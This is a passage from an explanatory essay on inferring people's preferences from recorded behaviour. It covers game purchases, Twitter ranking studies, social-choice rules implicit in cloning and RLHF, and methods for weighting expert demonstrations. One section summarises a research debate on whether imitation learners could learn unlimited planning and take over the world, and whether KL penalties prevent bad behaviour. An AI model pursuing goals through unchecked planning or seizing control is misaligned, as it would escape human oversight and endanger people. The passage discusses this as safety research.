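| Harsanyi | What the player would choose when calm and aware of the odds, costs and alternatives |
| Brandt | Whether the desire survives repeated, vivid thought about the facts |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Whether the player changes their choice after getting more information or suggestions |
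| Bernheim and Rangel | The same player's choices in different settings, and reasons for leaving any setting out |

### Regretted purchases and playing time

Players sometimes buy things in games that they did not want. In December 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, would pay $245 million to settle charges over unwanted purchases. According to the FTC, Fortnite's confusing button layout let players buy an item with a single press, so the game could charge people who were only trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. A clone trained on records of those button presses would learn to make the same purchases.

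In January 2025, the company behind Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC charges that included misleading players about the odds and real cost of loot boxes. If the FTC was right, these players meant to buy the boxes but did not know their true odds or cost. The settlement does not show how many would have refused had they known.

Heavy spending may also have different causes in different people. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that people with more severe gambling problems tended to spend more on loot boxes. The two measures shared about 5% of their variation, compared with 0.4% for gambling problems and spending on other in-game items. The association is modest, and its direction is unclear. Loot boxes may contribute to gambling problems or attract people who already have them. The survey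 also measured gambling problems rather than whether buyers regretted the boxes.

Long hours are also poor evidence of regret. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre and colleagues combined questionnaires from 38,935 players of seven games with playing times supplied by the publishers. They found little or no evidence that playing time affected well-being, although players' motivations appeared to matter. Some players might still be better off playing less, even if the average effect is near zero, but a developer could not identify them from playing time alone.

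### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Researchers have measured the gap more directly on social media by asking people about the posts an algorithm selects for them. Developers train a ranking algorithm to predict records of behaviour similar to those a clone learns from, although the algorithm doesn't act in the user's place. Twitter's algorithm, for example, predicted actions such as replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet.

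*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

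The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much answers varied among the recent tweets.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose to a simple list of recent ones, so their past engagement helped somewhat to predict what they wanted. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. The political tweets it chose were angrier, which may explain why people reacted to them but didn't want more.

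Milli and colleagues then ranked each reader's roughly 20 tweets by that reader's answers and kept the top ten. These contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents than the algorithm's ten. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

This makes it hard to treat the survey answers as considered preferences. On reflection, some readers might disown a wish to see only the other side attacked, while others would stand by it. The researchers asked for a quick judgement on each tweet, and nobody had time to think about how a year of such tweets would affect them. The researchers also had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, with 53% aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%.

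A later study used people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) with their answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithm's feed than posts that agreed with them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should favour, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based order.

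People may also have preferences about a feed as a whole. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) considered the diversity and balance of perspectives across a news feed as well as the individual posts. A program that adds up scores for individual posts would miss these preferences, much as a reward for each separate round leaves out a player's wish to complete a plan.

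### Predicting actions and inferring states of mind

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give a general explanation for such gaps. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has been buying only small bags to eat fewer of them. Because the small bags run out quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

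More data would improve the pantry's predictions without making it more useful to the owner. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the problem to sonar. A submarine crew measures how long a sound takes to return, but needs physics to turn that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Developers similarly need psychology to infer the state of mind behind an action. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also argue that algorithms can't reliably learn preferences from behaviour without such knowledge. Behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, so developers have to get that psychology from somewhere other than the behavioural record.

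Experts' behaviour raises the same problem. Studies that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite suggest that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A model trained to predict diagnoses will learn those made by tired radiologists along with the rest, and its developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Players presumably get tired too, so a clone trained on a whole evening of someone's play may copy mistakes that the player would have avoided in the first hour.

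Kleinberg and Mullainathan also discuss a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For white users in the United States, Facebook's feed ranked posts by Black friends lower, and the reverse was true for Black users. For Hindu users in India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content, yet users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show these patterns. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

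Milli and colleagues' participants favoured their own political side when asked directly, which counts against the idea that people are biased only when they act quickly. The researchers suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. Slowing people down can therefore remove one bias and leave another in place.

Higher engagement can make people worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which a platform's changes can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit. As an invented example, suppose the first match of an evening is worth 3 to a player, and each later match makes the evening worse by 0.5 because of lost sleep. After every match, the player starts another out of habit with probability p, so they play 1/(1 − p) matches on average. They open the game only if they expect the evening to be worth more than zero.

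| Chance of another match | Average matches once started | Worth of the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 |

If the developer makes the next match start automatically and the chance of playing another match rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the player plays more than twice as much but gets less than half as much out of it. At 0.9, they stop opening the game. Until then, the logs would appear to show growing enthusiasm. The published model also includes changes that make people more engaged and happier, so the logs don't show which kind of change has occurred.

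### From play to life

Even a preference that a player fully endorses may apply only inside the game. Someone who happily bankrupts their friends at Monopoly doesn't usually want them to be poor. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that players can take on a goal temporarily for the sake of the struggle to achieve it. They want to win while playing, but may not care much about it afterwards.

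Rules and consent also change what an action means. Attacking an opponent in *Bleeding Edge* injures nobody, and the opponent has joined a combat game to fight. Scams are a known part of *EVE Online*, so other players could have expected a pilot to swindle miners, whereas people don't have the same reason to expect it from their neighbours.

Players don't always behave consistently, even within one game. Some *Bleeding Edge* players mainly fought when playing one character and mainly fled when playing another. If switching characters can change how someone plays, a record of their attacks is weak evidence about how they behave at work.

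In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein studied 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and asked their carers about their behaviour. Carers did not report more aggression in teenagers who spent more time playing violent games. But the study measured only which games the teenagers played and for how long, so it doesn't show whether players who choose to attack more often than others in the same game also behave differently outside it.

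Other choices may transfer better, particularly when people give up something of real value to make them. Returning flowers in Koster and colleagues' game meant giving up money, while sharing an onion in Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game meant giving up only time and points. To use either record outside the game, a developer would need to observe the same people inside and outside it, which neither experiment did.

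### The case for settling for conduct

Stated preferences can also be inaccurate. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, partly because what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Milli and colleagues add that their participants may have grown tired of answering the same questions about each of 20 tweets. A player who says they hate a game but plays it every evening for ten years may be mistaken about their own preferences.

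Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that automatic responses can also be substantially better than careful decisions in predictable situations where people have had plenty of practice. A strong chess player may see a good move at once and be unable to explain it. A developer who replaced it with a move the player could explain would make the play worse.

Imitation also spares the developer from deciding which of a person's wishes are mistakes. It may be safer too. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they did. Since an advanced system should imitate people well, it would be unlikely to take control and then let humanity die out.

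Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised a doubt about this kind of argument. People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well will probably learn some form of planning, but may not learn it exactly. Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead or wants only a limited amount of something. The model might learn the planning without the limits and pursue a goal much further than any person would. He was unsure how serious the problem was, and suggested that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

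Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would rule this out. As they understand the argument, unlimited planning would include taking over the world to ensure success, and no recorded person has done anything like that. A model might still learn that people plan without limits in a few situations where their recorded actions happened to be optimal, but Cohen and Hutter think this rule would be more complicated than one in which people plan with human limits in every situation.

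Krueger had already discussed a similar reply in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post proposing imitation as a route to safe AI. He called the reply "a very good argument" but worried that a neural network might suddenly learn to plan during training and only later learn the limits people put on planning, leaving a dangerous period in between. Training on the data would eventually correct such a model, so the disagreement is partly about whether it could do harm before then. Neither side proposes an experiment to settle this.

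Nobody in any recording has had the chance to take over the world, so the fact that they didn't try is also weak evidence of what they would do with that power. Cohen and Hutter's case then depends more on their other claim, that very few people would accept human extinction. That seems right, but a person who didn't want everyone to die might still abuse total control in other ways.

The argument also covers only systems that imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine reinforcement learners that are penalised for straying too far from an imitator's behaviour. They say all the leading language models of the time were trained this way, and argue that the penalty can't be relied on to prevent bad behaviour.

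Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about extinction, their argument doesn't imply that an imitator gives people what they want. The pooled clone in the three-action game poses no threat to humanity, but it gambles in 40% of rounds even though, on reflection, none of its players want to gamble. An agent that had correctly worked out what the traders want could serve them much better. But if it pursued that goal through long-term planning, the safety argument for imitation would not apply to it.

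## Whose preferences count when players disagree

Suppose a developer knows that, on reflection, 55 of the 100 players of the three-action game want only to trade and the other 45 want only to hunt. The developer removes gambling and builds one agent to act for all of them. The players' preferences still don't determine what the agent should do, because it can't trade and hunt in the same round.

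If the agent trades in a share t of rounds and hunts in the rest, each trader gets t per round and each hunter gets 1 − t. The average over all players is

0.55t + 0.45(1 − t) = 0.45 + 0.10t

Three values of t have an obvious principle behind them:

| Share of trading | Each trader gets | Each hunter gets | Average | Principle that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | Highest total, or majority rule |
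| 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 | Influence in proportion to numbers |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The worst-off player does as well as possible |

Going from an even split to constant trading raises the average reward by only 0.05 and leaves every hunter with nothing. The 55:45 split also has the highest geometric mean of the players' rewards. Economists call this measure Nash welfare, and it falls to zero if any player gets nothing.

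More data won't settle the choice, because traders and hunters, unlike Noothigattu and colleagues' like-minded teachers, have no shared set of values to estimate.

### The rule inside each training method

A developer decides whose preferences count even without considering the question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from people's preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

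#### Sampling from the clone

A random dictatorship picks one person at random and does whatever that person most wants. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests that language models trained only to predict text implicitly work this way, with more influence for people who wrote more of the text. Sampling from a pooled clone is similar. If every player always did what they wanted and all played equally often, the clone would trade in 55% of rounds. With real recordings, the random draw is from the players' actions, including their mistakes.

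In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied which voting methods are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such method is to draw a ballot at random and select its first choice. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then a false first choice gets you something you like less. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

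Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof method based on rankings without ties is a lottery over two kinds of method. In one kind, only a single voter's ballot has any effect. In the other, the result is always one of two fixed options. If there are at least three options, and the method must never pick an option that everyone ranks below the same other option, only lotteries over dictators remain. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes that just one of these lotteries treats everybody equally, the one that gives each person the same chance of being drawn as dictator.

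This result is no reason to prefer the lottery when trading and hunting are the only options, because a majority vote between two options is also strategy-proof. Gibbard didn't mean it as a recommendation either. He thought all these methods were "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

One defect of a random dictatorship is that it rules out any compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose the developer adds fishing, which is worth 0.9 to every player but is nobody's favourite. The lottery never selects it, so traders can expect 0.55 per round and hunters 0.45, although all 100 players would prefer fishing to the lottery.

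A pooled clone also lacks the main advantage of a random dictatorship, which is that it gives people no incentive to act strategically. A hunter who wants the clone to hunt more can play for longer.

#### Taking the most common action

A greedy pooled clone chooses the most common action in each situation, which amounts to a plurality vote. This requires no measure of how much anyone cares, and with two options it gives the larger group what it wants. But it counts only first choices, so it also passes over fishing, and with more than two options it can pick something most people dislike. Suppose 40 players want to trade, 35 want to hunt deer and 25 want to hunt boar, and all the hunters would rather hunt the other animal than trade. Trading wins with 40 votes, although 60 players rank it last.

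When players share a goal, it helps that wrong answers split the vote. Here the vote-splitting works against people who agree about nearly everything.

#### Adding up rewards

A developer can also follow the utilitarian rule, averaging the players' reward functions and choosing the policy that scores highest on that average. This rule would favour fishing because it weighs how much each option is worth to each player.

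*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi in support of using weighted sums of people's utilities. If a group's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and any choice of weights depends on the scale used to measure each person's utility.

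Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, explain why behaviour can't provide that scale. Doubling someone's reward function leaves their own best policy unchanged, so we can't tell from their behaviour which version is right. But doubling it can change the best policy for the group. In the game with only trading and hunting, the policy that maximises the summed reward switches from constant trading to constant hunting once hunting is worth more than 55/45, or about 1.22, to each hunter.

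The sizes of rewards fitted with the exponential choice rule partly measure how consistently people choose. Suppose traders trade five times as often as they hunt, while hunters hunt ten times as often as they trade. The fitted advantage of trading is ln 5 = 1.61 for each trader, and that of hunting is ln 10 = 2.30 for each hunter. Summed over 55 traders and 45 hunters, these advantages come to 89 for trading and 104 for hunting. The agent would therefore always hunt, possibly only because hunters make fewer mistakes.

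### Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Developers often ask people to compare two options instead of inferring rewards from play. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a program to give each option a score. They fit the scores to the comparisons by assuming that people choose according to the exponential choice rule, with scores in place of rewards, and then train a model to produce high-scoring behaviour. They usually pool everyone's answers without recording who gave them.

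*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank the options by Borda count. In a Borda election with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a program that can give any option any score.

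At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins must equal the number of comparisons it actually won. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option that wins more often overall must have a higher score. An option's average win rate is its Borda points on a different scale, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda points.

Suppose fishing is now less popular. The 55 traders rank trading first, hunting second and fishing last. The 45 hunters rank hunting first, fishing second and trading last.

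| Option | Preferred to trading by | Preferred to hunting by | Preferred to fishing by | Average | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 110 | 0.99 |
| Hunting | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 145 | 1.52 |
| Fishing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 45 | 0 |

An agent trained on these scores will always hunt, even though a majority prefers trading to each of the other options. The scores imply that 63% of people would choose hunting over trading, but only 45% do. If the developer leaves fishing, which is nobody's first choice, out of the comparisons, trading gets the higher score and the agent trades instead.

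Whether hunting is the wrong result depends on how strongly players prefer one activity to the other. Suppose each player's first choice is worth 1 to them and trading is worth nothing to hunters. If hunting is worth 0.9 to traders, an agent that always hunts gives players an average of 0.945, compared with 0.55 for one that always trades. If hunting is worth 0.1 to traders, the agent that always hunts gives an average of 0.505, so trading is better. Players would answer every comparison the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by their average worth.

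They also find that the fitted scores do give that ranking when each person's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, excluding some unusual distributions. This condition resembles the one under which independent errors cancel, and it fails when a minority cares strongly about one option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

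Players can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda voting. In the game with fishing, if between 36 and 55 of the traders falsely said they preferred fishing to hunting, hunting's win rate would fall below trading's and the agent would trade.

#### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of scores instead of one, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The training data didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness ones. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, which indicated that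 the data lacked information about something that affected the raters' judgements.

They then used the low end of each range to rank answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into causing harm. The ordinary method ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, and the best version of the new method did for 13%. That version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary method. But ranking by the low end is also a rule for combining preferences. It favours options that nobody strongly dislikes, and a developer would need a reason to want that.

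### Choosing the rule openly

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the developer has accurately inferred the players' reward functions. They use each player's ranking of all possible policies, so the rewards don't need a common scale. A player's rank for a policy is the share of all policies that the player likes less. There are infinitely many policies, so they describe each one by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These descriptions form a geometric shape, and they measure a share of the policies as a share of the shape's volume.

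In the game with only trading and hunting, the shape is a line from 0% to 100% trading. A trader prefers a policy with 70% trading to 70% of the alternatives, and a hunter prefers it to 30% of them. Different rules then give different policies:

| Rule | How it chooses a policy | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Highest total of all players' ranks | 100% |
| Approval at 90% | Most players who rank it above 90% of policies | At least 90% |
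| Proportional veto | Each of the 100 players may rule out 1% of policies | 55% |
| Maximum quantile | Highest possible value for the lowest rank | 50% |

Under the proportional veto, the traders rule out every policy with less than 55% trading, and the hunters rule out every policy with more. So the developer can apply the principles behind the three splits without a common scale, but still has to choose among them.

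Alamdari and colleagues also prove that any game of the kind they study has a policy that every player ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. This holds however many players there are and however much they disagree.

The simulation used to test the rules has five warehouses. An inspector can visit one at a time, while problems develop in the others. Simulated stakeholders care about different warehouses and penalise incidents on different scales. The table gives averages over ten versions of each test. A lower Gini index means more equal results, and higher Nash welfare is better.

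| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

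Maximising total reward produced a policy that barely served one stakeholder. Plurality voting did much worse, producing a policy that was perfect for one stakeholder but failed to serve almost all the others. Under plurality, stakeholders vote only for policies that are optimal for them, and few stakeholders share an optimal policy.

The test favours rules that ignore scale. Alamdari and colleagues gave the stakeholders different scales, then rescaled everyone's results to between 0 and 1 before measuring equality. Rescaling is fair if the original differences in scale meant nothing. But if an incident hurt one stakeholder four times as much as another, the utilitarian rule correctly gave that stakeholder priority.

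Ranking policies by volume is also partly arbitrary. Suppose the developer adds a second forest, identical to the first, and treats hunting there as a separate action. Nobody's preferences have changed, but more of the possible policies now consist mostly of hunting. A trader therefore prefers a policy with only 29% trading to half of all policies, and the maximum-quantile rule selects that policy instead of the even split.

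### A policy for each group

A developer can avoid part of the conflict by training several policies. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people broadly agree on what a value such as safety means but differ in how much weight they give it. Their program learns one shared measure of each value, sorts people into clusters, and learns a set of weights and a policy for each cluster.

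The program has each person compare pairs of recordings, both overall and on each value. Like Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, it alternates between assigning people to clusters and refitting. As the policies improve, people compare recordings of the policies' behaviour, so that the measures work in the situations the policies reach.

In the first of two simulations, firefighters balance following professional practice against getting to people in danger at all costs. The 15 simulated people had five different sets of weights between them. The program found four clusters in eight of its ten runs and five in the other two. The cluster weights matched 97% of the simulated people's comparisons in a separate test set. An earlier version, which didn't include questions about the policies' own behaviour, always found two clusters and matched 92%.

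In the second simulation, a car had to balance reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The program sorted 28 people, who had 14 sets of weights among them, into four to six clusters. It matched 91% of their comparisons, compared with 77% for the earlier version.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that two clusters sometimes ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter simulation, only 47% of the clusters' weights led to policies that were among the best available compromises, though the rest were close. All the people were simulated, and they answered questions about each value, which gives much more information than a recording of play. With 14 sets of weights grouped into five clusters, some people share a policy with others who want something slightly different, so the program still has to combine preferences within each cluster.

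### One shared policy or several

If each player of the trading and hunting game can have a separate agent, every player gets 1, which is far better than any of the three splits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. Majority votes and averages suppress minority views, and the losses can add up, so that a user with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them in none of these respects.

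The paper also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once, but it concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. The claim that no way of combining different preferences is neutral doesn't depend on the theorem, since each of the three splits already favours somebody.

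Giving each player a separate agent works only if one player's agent doesn't affect the other players. In the flower-sharing game run by Koster and colleagues, one manager had to divide a single pool among four people, and four personal managers would have had to agree on a division. In *EVE Online*, an agent that swindles miners may do exactly what its pilot wants while harming the miners. Personalising the agents leaves the pilots to settle such a conflict in the game, where the one with the better agent will probably win.

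Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer can maximise total welfare in shared decisions while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose the developer of the shared trading and hunting agent guarantees everyone at least 0.4 per round. The best policy then trades in 60% of rounds, for an average of 0.51. Raising the minimum moves the agent towards the even split, and lowering it moves the agent towards constant trading. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can reproduce the expected effects of a random dictatorship, so a developer who prefers that rule doesn't need a separate model for each person. Both results assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the limits on harm also need utilities on a meaningful scale.

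A developer can also offer a small set of policies and let players choose. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers a similar problem on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by giving each a single score fitted to people's votes between pairs. In one of its examples, 40% of people dislike every chatbot in the top group. Moving one they like into that group would give them something to use. For the 100 players, one trading agent and one hunting agent would be enough. Someone who joined later and wanted only to fish would have no suitable agent, and the developer would have to decide how many such players justify adding a third.

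## What extra information can repair

Even after a developer has decided whose preferences count, recordings of play alone don't show what those preferences are. Extra information about the players, the goal of the game or the quality of the play can help, but each kind removes only some of the errors.

### Estimating who plays well

A simple addition is a note of who made each recording. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use these names to estimate how good each person is without asking anyone to grade the play. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that everyone in the recordings shares one true reward function but sees it with some distortion. In a game with one situation, person i's policy would be

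πᵢ(a) ∝ e^(βᵢ·(r(a) + εᵢ(a)))

Here r is the shared reward function, εᵢ(a) is how much person i overvalues or undervalues action a, and βᵢ is how consistently they choose what looks best to them. The program estimates all of these together, and people with a higher βᵢ have more influence on the estimate of r.

Suppose two players both want only to trade, but one has a weakness for gambling and the other for hunting:

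| | Trade | Hunt | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to the player who likes gambling | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Reward fitted to the player who likes hunting | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each player's own fitted reward ranks the wrong activity highest, but the average of these rewards ranks trading highest. IRLEED can recover this ranking because it penalises large distortions, which pulls r towards what the players have in common. Without the penalty, it could set r to zero and explain each player's behaviour entirely by their distortions.

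Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the recordings as one expert's, produces a policy that earns only the people's average reward, as a clone trained on the pooled recordings does. In a simulated grid world, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than the ordinary method's, averaged over many mixtures of bias and randomness.

Another test of IRLEED used two Atari games and combined recordings of a trained computer player with recordings of skilled people. The table compares IRLEED's scores with those of the standard method it builds on.

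| Training data | Space Invaders, standard | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Qbert, standard | Qbert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer player only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| People only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human recordings barely changed the standard method's scores but raised IRLEED's by 16% to 18%. People made the recordings in a web browser, with different colours and timing from the game used for testing, which is why neither method learned much from them alone. So the test may measure how well IRLEED handles mismatched recordings more than how well it corrects human mistakes.

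IRLEED is also not guaranteed to find the true reward function, because other combinations of r and the distortions can fit equally well. In the three-action game, it would probably recover the wrong one. Everyone gambles, so the smallest distortions are those that make gambling the shared goal and treat trading and hunting as individual deviations.

### Adding a few grades

*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls estimating expertise without any outside label "an inherently ill-posed problem". Its method requires someone to grade part of the data as good, okay or bad.

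The program cuts the graded recordings into short segments and notes each segment's position in its recording, since the same movement can be sensible at one stage and a sign of trouble at another. It learns to give higher scores to segments from better recordings. For each ungraded recording, it calculates what share of its segments score like good ones. The developer keeps the recordings with the highest shares and trains an ordinary behavioural clone on them.

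Kuhar and colleagues tested this on 300 recordings in which six people steered a simulated robot arm to fit a square nut onto a peg. In the harder version of the test, only recordings by some of the people had grades, and the program had to choose 50 recordings made by the others.

| How the 50 recordings were chosen | Good recordings among them | Clone's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 20% |
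| By similarity to an expert's policy | 23 | 38% |
| By Learning to Discern | 39 | 44% |
| By their true grades | 50 | 46% |

The program did nearly as well as someone who knew all the grades, but half of the 300 recordings had grades, so this doesn't show how well it would do with only a few. On a real robot that stacked blocks, the method raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, but Kuhar and colleagues had only ten attempts to judge by.

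They acknowledge that discarding whole recordings wastes the good parts of bad ones. For a varied group of players, a bigger difficulty is that the grader has to assume a goal, which some players may not share. It's fairly clear whether a nut is on a peg, but a grader who thinks the three-action game is about trading would mark the hunters' recordings as bad. The program would then remove the hunters' preferences along with any clumsy play.

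Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, avoid grades by assuming that all the teachers mean to show one fairly simple policy, and that what each of them meant to do is close to what they did. To find a consistent policy, their program may move each recorded action by up to a set distance. The developer sets a small distance for experts and a larger one for beginners.

The method suits a robot arm that sometimes misses the puck at air hockey, one of the tasks Sagheb and Losey tested with human teachers, but it suits the boat and the island less well. One group steers 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right, so a limit of 5 degrees would only smooth out small wobbles on each route. With a limit of 30 degrees, the only heading within the limit for both groups is straight ahead, into the island. Sagheb and Losey recommend the method for teachers who share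 an intention, and the developer has to know that the teachers do.

### Adding a known goal

If a game has an agreed goal, its rules determine how good each result is. A developer can use that information to improve a clone through reinforcement learning or search (looking ahead at what each action might lead to). But the improved agent may stop playing like a person, which would make it a poor partner for people.

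Diplomacy is a good test because it is hard to get far without another player's support. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, all moving at the same time, and a player wins by holding more than half of the centres. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned this game by playing against copies of itself. It became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with anyone other than its own copies.

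#### The penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called piKL that holds an agent close to a human clone while it pursues the game's reward. The agent maximises

u(π) − λ Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

where u(π) is the expected reward of the agent's policy π, and τ is the clone's policy. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from τ. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows quickly if the agent favours actions that people hardly ever take. The weight λ sets how much expected reward the agent will give up to stay close to human play.

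With the other players' behaviour held fixed, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the reward the agent can expect after action a. Suppose a developer applies this to the pooled clone of the three-action game, having learned that the agent will serve a trader, so trading is worth 1 and everything else 0:

| Weight λ | Trade | Hunt | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 32% | 28% | 40% |
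| 1 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A large weight reproduces the clone, and a small one produces an agent that only maximises the reward. In between, the agent still gambles more often than it hunts, in the ratio 40 to 28, because the reward treats the two alike and their relative frequency comes from the players' habits. This is useful in Diplomacy, where many moves are about equally good but only some of them make sense to the other players.

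The formula has the same form as the earlier choice rule. The worth is the game's reward and the pull comes from the clone, because the developer has decided that only that reward counts as worth.

#### Better play and better predictions

Jacob and colleagues found that adding a short search to a clone makes it stronger and, up to a point, better at predicting people. They tested this with Maia, the chess clone, and a clone of professional Go players. The table shows how often each program's first choice was the human move.

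| Players predicted | Clone alone | With search, best weight | With search, smallest weight tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
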